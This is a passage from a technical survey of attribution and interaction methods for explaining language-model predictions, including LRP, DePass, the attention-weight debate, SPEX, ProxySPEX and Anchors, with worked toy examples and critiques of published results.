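Apart from rounding errors, Sequential Integrated Gradients ranks words the same way as leave-one-out with a mask token. Enguehard shows that the scores for the numbers in a word's embedding add up to F(x) minus F(x with that word masked), which is the leave-one-out score. Enguehard then rescales all the scores in a text together, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The path therefore has no effect on the ranking, and one ordinary run of the model per word could replace the 50 gradient calculations per word. With those calculations, scoring 2,000 IMDb reviews took about five days with BERT. The results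 are good evidence for leave-one-out, which Enguehard didn't include in the comparison, although a test that removes words favors a method that scores words by removing them. Like leave-one-out, the method lacks completeness.

### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the target score at the output among the numbers in the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers, the type of network behind BERT and Llama. The paper describes the principle as keeping the total relevance the same at every layer.

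In a layer that only adds up weighted inputs, relevance propagation divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, their shares are 0.6 and 0.2. When contributions nearly cancel, such as +3 and −2.9, the shares become very large (24 and −23.2), so a common version adds a small constant to the sum of the contributions before dividing by it.

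Transformers contain layers that do more than add their inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that each type of layer needs its own rule, and that early versions of relevance propagation for transformers left out the blocks between the attention layers. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat and colleagues developed rules for the remaining layers, of which attention and normalization are the most difficult.

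An attention layer multiplies a weight by the content it applies to, and both depend on the text. If the weight is 0.5 and the content is 4, the product is 2. Gradient × input credits each factor with the full 2, for a total of 4, whereas AttnLRP credits each factor with 1, for a total of 2.

A normalization layer divides all the numbers at one position by their overall size, so doubling them all leaves the output unchanged. The gradient × input scores across such a layer therefore add up to zero, and relevance disappears. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, so the relevance passes through. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of this approach, gradient × input with altered slopes at these layers, which still takes only one backward pass.

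Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product is a convention, and it can make the scores depend on how a programmer wrote the network. For example, a gets a quarter of the relevance if a layer computes (a × b) × c but half if it computes a × (b × c), even though the output is the same. Integrated Gradients avoids this because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole.

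Researchers are still revising the rules for relevance propagation. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules also need to account for each token's position, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines where LRP scores differ from those obtained by removing tokens. The method is also laborious to apply to new models because each layer has its own rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this by following the record of elementary operations that training software already keeps.

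### Splitting the forward pass

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, work from the input to the output instead. DePass splits the list of numbers at every position into one part per input token:

1. At the start, each position's embedding belongs entirely to its own token.
2. Attention layers move the parts between positions using the weights from the ordinary run.
3. Normalization layers divide every part by the divisor from the ordinary run.
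4. In the blocks between attention layers, each neuron keeps its original output, and DePass divides this output among the tokens. A token gets a larger share if its part matches the neuron's input pattern better.
5. At the end, the parts give each token a score, and the scores add up exactly to the model's raw score for the chosen answer.

For one prompt about an artist who lives in Berlin, the model answered "Germany". The word "capital" got a score of 5.27, "Berlin" 3.48 and "artist" 1.14.

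On two datasets of short prompts with Llama-2-13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradient or attention methods. When the model received only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well. Hong and colleagues also gave models false information along with factual questions, then masked the 30% of tokens that contributed most to an internal signal of untruthfulness. On one dataset, the false information had lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 58% to 10%, and masking with DePass raised it to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method. On a second dataset, the earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models.

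Each token's share can be wrong even though the total is exact. Because the attention weights are fixed, a word gets no credit for directing attention to another word. Step 4 also uses a softmax, which gives a positive share even to tokens that contributed nothing. If one token contributes 2 to a neuron's input and nine others contribute 0, the first gets e²/(e² + 9), or 45% of the output, and the nine irrelevant tokens share the other 55%. Hong and colleagues compare alternatives to the softmax, but any such rule is a choice, like AttnLRP's equal split. They describe the extra computing time as minimal, though memory could become a problem for long texts because every position stores a part for every token.

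### The dispute over attention weights

An attention layer gives every position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Many researchers displayed these weights as explanations because they look like importance scores and need no extra computation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights work as explanations in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common before transformers.

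Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with other scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. In a simpler network that processes each word without its context, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from different words before the attention layer receives it. A high weight at the position of "waste" would then apply to a blend of "waste" and the text around it.

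They also changed the attention weights directly. Shuffling them at random often barely affected the prediction, and a targeted search found very different weights that changed it by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", yet the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive both times. Exceptions included medical records of diabetes patients, where a few words were decisive and changing the weights did change the prediction.

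Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the evidence from altered weights. A trained part of the network computes the real weights, whereas Jain and Wallace set new ones separately for each text. It's possible that no actual model would produce these new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

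Their own experiments began with a network whose attention weights were all equal. On two news datasets it did almost as well as the normal network (on one, its F1 score was 0.960 compared with 0.964, where 1 is perfect). Changing the weights can't reveal much on a task that doesn't need attention. They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. The models managed this, but their weights differed less from the originals than those found by Jain and Wallace's search.

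Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that scores each word without any context. On IMDb, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with those from an imitator. The original weights evidently contain information about which words are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for the task without being the reason for a particular prediction, so this result doesn't establish faithfulness.

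The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that different weights can accompany the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input tokens would choose attention over methods designed to produce them. Akula and Zhu's *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) concluded from experiments with people that attention doesn't work as an explanation even for tasks where it correlates well with other scores, though the experiments measured trust and reliance rather than faithfulness. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) said the debate was unlikely to end soon.

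Raw attention weights now serve mostly as baselines that take little compute or as inputs to a larger calculation, as in DePass. Attention rollout, a common example, combines the weights from all layers. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, found that on DistilBERT rollout often highlighted punctuation and the marker at the start of the text instead of words that express sentiment. That comparison relied on inspecting examples, so it is weak evidence about faithfulness.

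### Gradient methods for generative models

A generative model produces a probability for every possible next token, so a gradient method has to choose which aspect of this output to explain. Liu and colleagues' *Jacobian Scopes* offers three options and scores each input token t by

influenceₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖₂

Jₜ contains the derivatives of the network's final internal state with respect to the token's embedding, and v is a direction in that state. The *Semantic Scope* uses the direction that raises the raw score of one chosen word, so its score equals the gradient's L2 norm. The *Fisher Scope* uses the direction in which a small change most alters the whole set of probabilities. The *Temperature Scope* uses the direction that makes the model more or less certain. Each scope needs only one backward pass and gives unsigned scores.

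In one example, the Semantic Scope traced a model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". A signed score would also have shown whether each word raised or lowered the prediction.

Liu and colleagues tested six small models on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the drop in the correct token's log-probability. The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 settings, but usually by a small margin. With Llama-3.2 1B on the first task, the changes in log-probability were −1.32 for the Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient × input, −1.19 for Integrated Gradients and −0.26 for random tokens. Choosing the best of three Scopes after seeing the results also gave the new methods an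 advantage. The plain gradient norm beat gradient × input in six settings and lost in six, so it's unclear from these tests which reduction is better.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that slopes alone miss too much. Their score for a token is

attention flow × (½ × curvature + ½ × masking effect)

The attention flow estimates how much of the token's content reaches the position that makes the prediction. Curvature measures how quickly the slopes change around the token's embedding, and the masking effect measures how much masking the token changes the next-token probabilities. None of these parts can be negative, so HETA scores have no sign either.

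Pramanik and colleagues justify using curvature with the example of log(1 + eᶻ), which is almost flat when z is very negative, even though a large enough change in z would matter. But the curvature is also almost zero there. At z = −10, both the slope and the curvature are about 0.000045. Only a finite change, such as masking, would reveal the effect.

The paper reports large gains for HETA. On a test that perturbs the input according to the scores, HETA got 10.3 with GPT-J, and the best of nine other methods got 2.05. Another test joined a story to a science passage that answered a question and checked whether the scores favored the passage. HETA got 5.10 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the next best method got 3.78. However, the paper defines this measure as the passage's share of the total score minus the story's share, with all shares adding up to 1. With non-negative scores,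 this difference can't exceed 1, so the published numbers must use some other scale.

A test of the separate parts suggests that masking accounts for much of HETA's performance. Full HETA agreed with labels of the relevant words from two OpenAI models at an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for masking alone and 0.68 for curvature alone. Curvature is also slow to compute. Full HETA took 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens and 1,230 seconds for texts of 2,048 tokens, though approximations cut the second figure to 580. However, the full score was more stable when a sentence changed from active to passive voice, with a rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.70 for masking alone.

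## Scoring combinations of words

An attribution score gives a word's whole effect as one number, so it can't show that negation reverses the effect. In "not good", the effect of "good" was +0.4 without "not" and −0.3 with it, and its Shapley value was the average of the two, +0.05.

An *interaction* is the part of a joint effect that the words' separate effects don't account for. For "not" and "good", the calculation uses all four outputs of the toy classifier:

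0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7

This isn't the same as the score of the phrase, which is the change from no words (0.5) to "not good" (0.1).

| Part of the effect | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| "not" by itself | −0.1 |
| "good" by itself | +0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.7 |
| The phrase "not good" | **−0.4** |

The phrase score shows how the phrase affected the review's probability, but it doesn't reveal negation either. Two words that each independently lower the probability by 0.2 also give a phrase score of −0.4. Only the interaction distinguishes this case from negation, because it is zero when the words don't affect each other.

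Real models have the same problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. A reader who then expects "fails" to be positive in other reviews will be wrong.

### Pairs, triples and the number of combinations

In a longer text, the interaction of two words can depend on the other words. If S is a set of other words that are present, the interaction of words i and j is

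v(S with both) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

An *interaction index* is a rule for averaging this over the possible sets S. The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices weight the sets by the same principles as the Banzhaf and Shapley values for single words. In the earlier review "Great film. Not.", the target score drops only when all three words are present, so "great" and "film" have an interaction of zero without "not" and −0.6 with it. Both indices average these to −0.3.

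Larger groups need more terms. A three-word interaction is the output with all three words, minus the outputs for the three pairs, plus the outputs for the three single words, minus the output for no words. For "Great film. Not." this gives −0.6, while every smaller group scores zero. Researchers call this an *AND interaction* because the effect requires every word in the group.

The number of possible word groups grows very quickly with group size. The average IMDb review has 232 words, which form 26,796 pairs, about 2 million triples and about 5.4 billion groups of five. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that list every interaction up to a given size can handle only about 20 units.

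### Building a tree from the bottom up

One way to avoid the full list is to consider only phrases. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced *contextual decomposition* (CD) for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The user chooses a phrase, and CD splits every number inside the network into a part that comes only from the phrase and a part that involves other words.

The important step is multiplication, which LSTMs use to control how much new content they store. Suppose the network multiplies a control value of 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from the phrase, by a content value of 2.0, of which 1.5 comes from the phrase, to get 1.0. CD credits the phrase with 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The remaining 0.55, which includes the products that mix phrase and context, goes to the part not credited to the phrase. The phrase's score is its share of the final output.

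In a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite", CD scored "used to be" as strongly negative and "my favorite" as strongly positive. The older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, which Murdoch and colleagues consider a failure. But a negative score may be right for someone who wants to know the effect of deleting "favorite", just as −0.3 was right for deleting "good".

CD doesn't choose the phrases. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended it to other networks and automated the search. Their *agglomerative contextual decomposition* (ACD) takes a text and a trained network and builds a tree:

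1. It scores each word with CD and selects the highest-scoring ones.
2. It forms candidate phrases by adding one adjacent word to each selected group.
3. It ranks each candidate by its score minus the score of the group it grew from, and adds the top candidates to the tree.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the tree includes every word.

For "not very good", the tree first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative.

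The difference in step 3 includes the added word's own contribution as well as its interaction with the group. Suppose a group's score in the toy example is the change from adding it to an empty text. Adding "not" to "good" then changes the score from +0.4 to −0.4. That difference of −0.8 includes the −0.1 that "not" contributes by itself. Adding "good" to "not" changes the score by only −0.3, so the same merger gets a different rank depending on which word it starts from.

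The trees can still help locate a mistake. For one film review, an LSTM correctly treated "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became positive only when the tree joined the two phrases, which suggests that the model erred in combining them.

Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to pick the more accurate of two models using such explanations. On film reviews, the students did significantly better with ACD than with Integrated Gradients or removal scores, but not significantly better than with plain CD. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the tree itself helped.

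An interaction can be calculated only if each part's score does not depend on the other part. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) found that CD and ACD scores do not meet this condition because they change with the surrounding words. Their alternative, *Sampling and Occlusion* (SOC), replaces the words near a phrase with words proposed by a language model, measures the effect of removing the phrase in 20 such contexts, and averages the results.

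On BERT, SOC's phrase scores correlated at 0.66 with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.31 for CD and 0.37 for ACD. This agreement is evidence that SOC's scores are plausible. Because SOC averages over invented contexts, its scores describe a phrase's usual effect on the model, which may differ from its effect in this review.

### Splitting from the top down

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, work in the other direction. Their method, HEDGE, needs only the text and the model's outputs:

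1. It starts with the whole text as one span.
2. For every possible cut in every current span, it calculates the interaction between the two pieces.
3. It makes the cut with the lowest interaction and scores both pieces.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every span is a single word.

HEDGE uses the Shapley interaction index with padding in place of missing words. To limit the number of model runs, it considers only two neighboring spans as context. A span's score is the probability of the predicted class minus the highest probability of any other class when the input contains only that span. In the toy example, "not good" gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in favor of "negative". This score has no baseline, so if the model favors "negative" on an empty text, every span gets some credit for a negative prediction.

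For the negative review "a waste of good performance", the tree gives "waste of good" the highest score. When Chen and colleagues built the tree from the bottom up with the same interaction measure, "waste" and "good" came together only at the last step. They explain that interaction estimates are less accurate at the bottom level because it has more pieces, and that errors accumulate with each merge.

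Oddly, HEDGE's published formula picks the lowest interaction, not the one closest to zero. Words that repeat the same evidence have negative interactions, so in a negative review HEDGE would tend to separate "dull" from "slow" before it separated two words that don't affect each other.

Nine crowdworkers tried to guess an LSTM's predictions on 100 IMDb reviews from the top-scored word or phrase. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD. With only 100 reviews, the gap between HEDGE and LIME could easily be due to chance. When HEDGE explained BERT instead, guesses matched only 75% of the time, although BERT was the more accurate model. Chen and colleagues suggest this may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another possibility is that BERT depends more on context, so a phrase of at most five words leaves out more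 of what determines its prediction.

All these trees join only adjacent words, so in "I did not find this film good", a span that contains "not" and "good" must also contain "find this film". *PE* (2024) notes that a later method removed this restriction from HEDGE but was slow.

### SPEX: finding interactions without listing them

SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) can find interactions between units anywhere in a text of about 1,000 units. It describes each altered text as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every unit that is present. The target score is then a function of that row, and any such function can be written exactly as a sum:

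f(row) = Σ ± F(T)

The sum covers every set T of units, including the empty set. A term has a plus sign if an even number of the units in T are present and a minus sign if the number is odd. The numbers F(T) are *Fourier coefficients*. Multiplying F(T) by −2 once for each unit in T gives the Banzhaf score of T.

| Set T | F(T) in the toy classifier | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.475 | 1 | 0.475, the average output |
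| "not" | 0.225 | −2 | −0.45 |
| "good" | −0.025 | −2 | +0.05 |
| "not" and "good" | −0.175 | 4 | **−0.70** |

The single-word results are the Shapley values, which equal Banzhaf values when there are only two words. The best straight line in the section on LIME missed every output by 0.175 because a line has no term for the interaction between the two words, which the last coefficient measures.

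Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients to AND interactions because each coefficient is an average over all outputs, which keeps random variation small. An AND interaction among five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, and their errors accumulate.

A text of n units has 2ⁿ coefficients, so SPEX assumes that almost all of them are close to zero (*sparsity*) and that the large ones involve only a few units. It searches for the large ones as follows.

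**Designing the masks.** SPEX gives every unit a random eight-bit code. The codes determine 256 masks, each of which specifies which units to hide. SPEX runs the model on all 256 and applies a Fourier transform to the outputs. This gives 256 totals, each the sum of a huge number of coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many totals will contain just one of them. SPEX does this three times with different codes.

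A total doesn't show which set of units its large coefficient belongs to. To find out, SPEX runs the masks again with some units flipped, so that hidden ones return and present ones disappear. A flip reverses a coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped units. In the toy example, flipping "not" and then flipping "good" gives these signs:

| Set | Sign reversed by flipping "not"? | Sign reversed by flipping "good"? |
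|---|---|---|
| "not" | Yes | No |
| "good" | No | Yes |
| "not" and "good" | Yes | Yes |

Flipping one word at a time would take 200 rounds for a 200-word text. SPEX instead uses a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications, to choose groups of words to flip, and needs only 40 rounds. With the unflipped round, the total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model runs.

The pattern of reversed signs encodes which units are in the set. The other coefficients in the same total add noise that can make some signs wrong, but a standard decoding algorithm can correct a limited number of errors. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, recovery is guaranteed if the number of units in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. For example, a set of three words is guaranteed to be recovered with up to two wrong signs.

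Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other totals that contain it. A total that contained two large coefficients may then contain only one, so SPEX can decode that one too. SPEX repeats this until it finds no new coefficients.

The recovered coefficients form a surrogate that predicts the target score for any mask. One can compute Shapley values, Banzhaf values and interaction scores from it without running the model again.

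### How well the surrogate fits

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DROP questions require operations such as counting over a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The units were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets. For questions, the target score measured how likely the model was to give its original answer.

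The table shows R² on random masks, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. "Full list" means the best result from a method that includes every interaction up to some size.

| Dataset and number of units | SPEX | Best single-unit scores | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | Not feasible |
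| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | Not feasible |

SPEX always beat the single-unit scores, but the margin varied widely. The full list did slightly better on shorter HotpotQA examples, so SPEX's main advantage is that it still works on long texts.

The test masks were random, so these figures measure how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on texts missing about half their units. An interaction that matters in such unusual texts may matter less in the intact review.

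Kang and colleagues also changed the classic trolley problem so that the trolley headed away from the five people. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. SPEX found an interaction among four words (both uses of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever") that counted against the correct answer. Kang and colleagues suggest the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

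With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's irrelevant last sentence. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, which supports those scores. But most of them were for single words, so the test is weaker evidence for the interactions.

### ProxySPEX: fewer model runs

Tens of thousands of runs take too much computation for many language models. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of units has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually have large ones too. For the strongest interactions, on average over 80% of the subsets with one unit fewer were also among the strongest.

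ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The method then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest.

The toy classifier shows why trees suit this task. A tree splits on "not" first because its average effect is −0.45. "Good" looks unimportant at first, with an average effect of only +0.05, but its effects within the two branches are +0.4 and −0.3, which are easy to find.

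Computing time fell by less than the number of runs did, by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for the image-caption model CLIP. With the same limited number of runs, ProxySPEX also fitted the models roughly 15% to 25% better than linear scores did. The original SPEX often did no better than linear scores with so few runs.

The evidence for the hierarchy comes from explanations of DistilBERT on 20 film reviews and CLIP on 20 image captions. Neither is a large generative model, but ProxySPEX worked well on question answering with Llama, which is indirect evidence that the hierarchy also holds there.

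*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) still uses the trees but computes the interaction scores directly from them. This avoids converting Fourier coefficients into scores, which can take a great deal of computation if the user keeps most of the coefficients.

### When the interactions aren't sparse

Several recent experiments provide evidence that interactions in language models are sparse. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reproduced a model's output on every masked version of an input with little error, using only the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pooled interactions from 20 inputs and found that the vast majority were close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same pattern for models including Qwen3-8B and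 Phi-4, and gives conditions under which it should occur. One condition is that the network doesn't rely on interactions among very many units.

Running every masked version is possible only with few units, so this kind of test can't settle the matter for a text of 1,000 words. The number of coefficients that SPEX finds can't settle it either. Its surrogates averaged 370 coefficients (37% of all possible ones) for reviews of 8 to 15 words, but only 82 for reviews of more than 1,000 words. The number probably fell because SPEX missed more of the small interactions in long reviews, not because long reviews have fewer interactions, since R² also fell from 1.00 to 0.71.

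Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. If many coefficients are large, most totals contain several of them, and the signs no longer identify a single set. ProxySPEX can fail even when the function is sparse. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten groups of five units, in which no smaller subset of a group had an effect, and the trees fitted it poorly. Splitting on the first unit of such a group does not improve a tree's fit, because no unit has an effect by itself.

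Sparsity also depends on the type of interaction. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative if it contains at least one of "dull", "slow" and "lifeless". Representing this rule with AND interactions takes seven numbers of equal magnitude: +1 for each word, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. A single *OR interaction*, whose effect appears if any word in the group is present, represents the same rule with one number. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* uses both types.

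### Can people use a list of interactions?

A short list can be clear and quick to check. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Most lists are longer. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to preserve the full surrogate's fit on film reviews and image captions. Each coefficient applies to a group of units that may be far apart, and a word can appear in several groups with opposite signs, so highlighting can't show these scores as easily as single-word scores. Both SPEX papers say that interactions are slow or difficult to read and call for better visualizations, but neither tests whether people understand a model better with them.

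A program can use the list of coefficients without displaying it. Butler and colleagues used the surrogate to find the group of units whose removal would most change its prediction, then removed those units from the real input. On all four of their datasets, this changed the model's output more than removing the units with the highest linear scores. The user sees a set of words instead of 200 coefficients, but the set doesn't show how the words affect each other.

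## Rules: finding words that are enough to fix the prediction

Someone who only wants to know what determined a prediction may need two or three words rather than 200 interaction coefficients. Rule methods such as Anchors search directly for a small set of words that is enough to preserve the prediction.

An anchor's *precision* is the share of altered texts that still get the original prediction when the anchor's words stay in place. Its *coverage* is how often the rule applies. The toy classifier labels "not good" as negative, and the classifier's four outputs determine the precision of each possible rule.

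| Words kept | Possible texts and their outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | neither word (0.5), "not" (0.4), "good" (0.9), "not good" (0.1) | 0.5 |
| "good" | "good" (0.9), "not good" (0.1) | 0.5 |
| "not" | "not" (0.4), "not good" (0.1) | **1** |

The anchor is "not", because both texts that contain it are negative. Keeping "good" is no better than keeping nothing.

The Shapley values for the same text, −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", show the size of each word's effect. The anchor shows only that the prediction stays negative as long as "not" is present. It doesn't distinguish 0.4 from 0.1, since both count as negative. But a reader can apply it to another text without adding up values.

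### How the search works

A text of 20 words has over a million possible anchors, so the program builds them up one word at a time:

1. It starts with an empty rule and forms a candidate from each word in the text.
2. For each candidate, it makes altered copies of the text. The candidate's words stay, and every other word has a one-half chance of being replaced.
3. It runs the model on the copies and estimates the candidate's precision.
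4. It keeps the ten candidates with the highest precision, extends each by one more word, and repeats steps 2 and 3.
5. It accepts a candidate once it is confident that the precision is at least 0.95. If several qualify, it prefers the one with the highest coverage, which in practice usually means the shortest.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. If 97 of 100 copies keep the prediction, the true precision could still be as low as about 0.92, so the program needs more copies before it can accept the candidate. Ribeiro and colleagues reduce the number of runs by treating the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts. The program keeps sampling the candidate that looks best and the rival that could still turn out to be better, and rarely samples the rest. Their explanations took a few seconds to a few minutes to compute.

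The published method and the official code replace words differently. The published method replaces a word with a random one that has the same part of speech, and words with similar meanings are more likely to be chosen. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, report that the official code doesn't offer this option. As of February 2023, it inserted "UNK" by default and could use words proposed by BERT instead. The code therefore tests rules on a different kind of text from the one the paper describes.

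The default also changes what coverage means. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the share of altered texts that contain the anchor. If each word is kept with probability ½, every two-word anchor has a coverage of ¼ and every three-word anchor ⅛, however common the words are. Lopardo and colleagues instead use the share of texts in a collection that contain the anchor. In their example, a restaurant review calls the menu "great" and ends "The service is not bad, prices are fine." The anchor for its positive prediction is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

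### Which words end up in an anchor

Lopardo and colleagues studied what the search picks by analyzing an idealized version that checks every possible set of words. Among the sets that reach the threshold, it keeps the shortest and then selects the most precise of those. They applied it to models that take TF-IDF values as input. These values are word counts weighted by rarity, and Mardaoui and Garreau used them for LIME.

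When precision is computed exactly, a word the model ignores provably never appears in the anchor. The official code estimates precision from samples, so it may include such a word if the word seems to raise precision by chance.

For linear models, the anchor contains the words with the largest positive products of coefficient and rarity, added starting with the largest until the precision is high enough. Suppose these products are +2 for "superb", +1.5 for "fresh", −1 for "slow" and −1.5 for "noisy", and the model calls a review positive if the total is above zero. A review with all four words has a total of +1. Keeping "superb" preserves the prediction in seven of the eight combinations of the other words, for a precision of 0.875. Keeping "fresh" preserves it in six. If the required precision is 0.95, the anchor needs both "superb" and "fresh", and it doesn't show the reader the two criticisms.

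An anchor can leave out a necessary word if the text repeats that word often enough. Lopardo and colleagues consider a model that predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times and isn't in the anchor, all four copies disappear in 1/16 of the samples. "Good" alone then has a precision of 0.938, which is too low, so the anchor includes both words. With a fifth "very", all the copies disappear in only 1/32 of the samples, the precision of "good" rises to 0.969, and the anchor no longer includes "very". The official code behaved this way in most of 100 runs. LIME avoids this problem because it deletes every occurrence of a word at once.

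The resulting rule is misleading because it implies that "good" is enough for a positive prediction, but this model does not predict positive for any review that contains "good" without "very".

Lopardo and colleagues also tested how well the theory predicts the anchors that the official code finds. They ranked the words of each review by coefficient times rarity, took as many top words as the anchor had, and used the Jaccard index to measure their overlap with the anchor. For logistic models, the average overlap was 0.69 on restaurant reviews but only 0.35 on Yelp and 0.32 on IMDb. When they included only predictions with a probability below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

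The overlap is lower for confident predictions because many different anchors pass the test. A review full of praise usually stays positive after losing half its words. If it stays positive 97% of the time with no words protected, then an anchor consisting of any word the model ignores, such as "the", also has a precision of 0.97. The official code picks roughly at random among the sets that qualify. An anchor's precision therefore means little until one compares it with the precision of keeping no words.

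For neural networks, they replaced the coefficient with the gradient with respect to each word's TF-IDF value. The overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 across three networks and three datasets, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for the less confident predictions. They suggest using this ranking as a faster substitute for the search when the gradients are available. But these networks take only word counts as input, so the result may not hold for models in which a word's effect depends on its position and neighbors.

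### Does an anchor hold for other texts?

People will naturally apply a rule to texts other than the one it came from. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on tables, with three datasets and three types of model. They applied anchors to rows that had not been used to find them, and the anchors correctly predicted the model's output for 93.4% to 99.7% of the rows they covered. But the altered rows used to find these anchors came from real data, so they resembled the test rows. A review with half its words replaced by "UNK" resembles other reviews much less.

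Ribeiro and colleagues' closest experiment to this test used two pictures instead of reviews. In it, 26 students predicted how a model would answer questions about the pictures, and they could say "I don't know". The table shows the results for each picture.

| Explanation seen | Questions attempted | Correct when attempted | Correct out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 31% | 62%, 68% | 24%, 21% |
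| One from LIME | 72%, 54% | 58%, 76% | 41%, 41% |
| One anchor | 32%, 27% | 93%, 99% | 30%, 27% |

The students were nearly always right when they answered using an anchor, but they attempted only about three questions in ten. With LIME, they predicted more answers correctly overall but also made far more mistakes. Anchors are the better choice if a wrong guess about the model would do harm.

An anchor can also expose a flaw that a list of plausible words would hide. When asked what animal was in a picture of a dog, the model answered "dog", and the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to the nonsensical question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

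Some anchors are too specific to be useful for other inputs. When a prediction is close to the decision boundary, almost any change reverses it, so the rule has to fix nearly every feature. In one example, a model gave a person a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor had conditions on nine of the twelve columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same text, though they expect this to be rare.

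### Guarantees instead of samples

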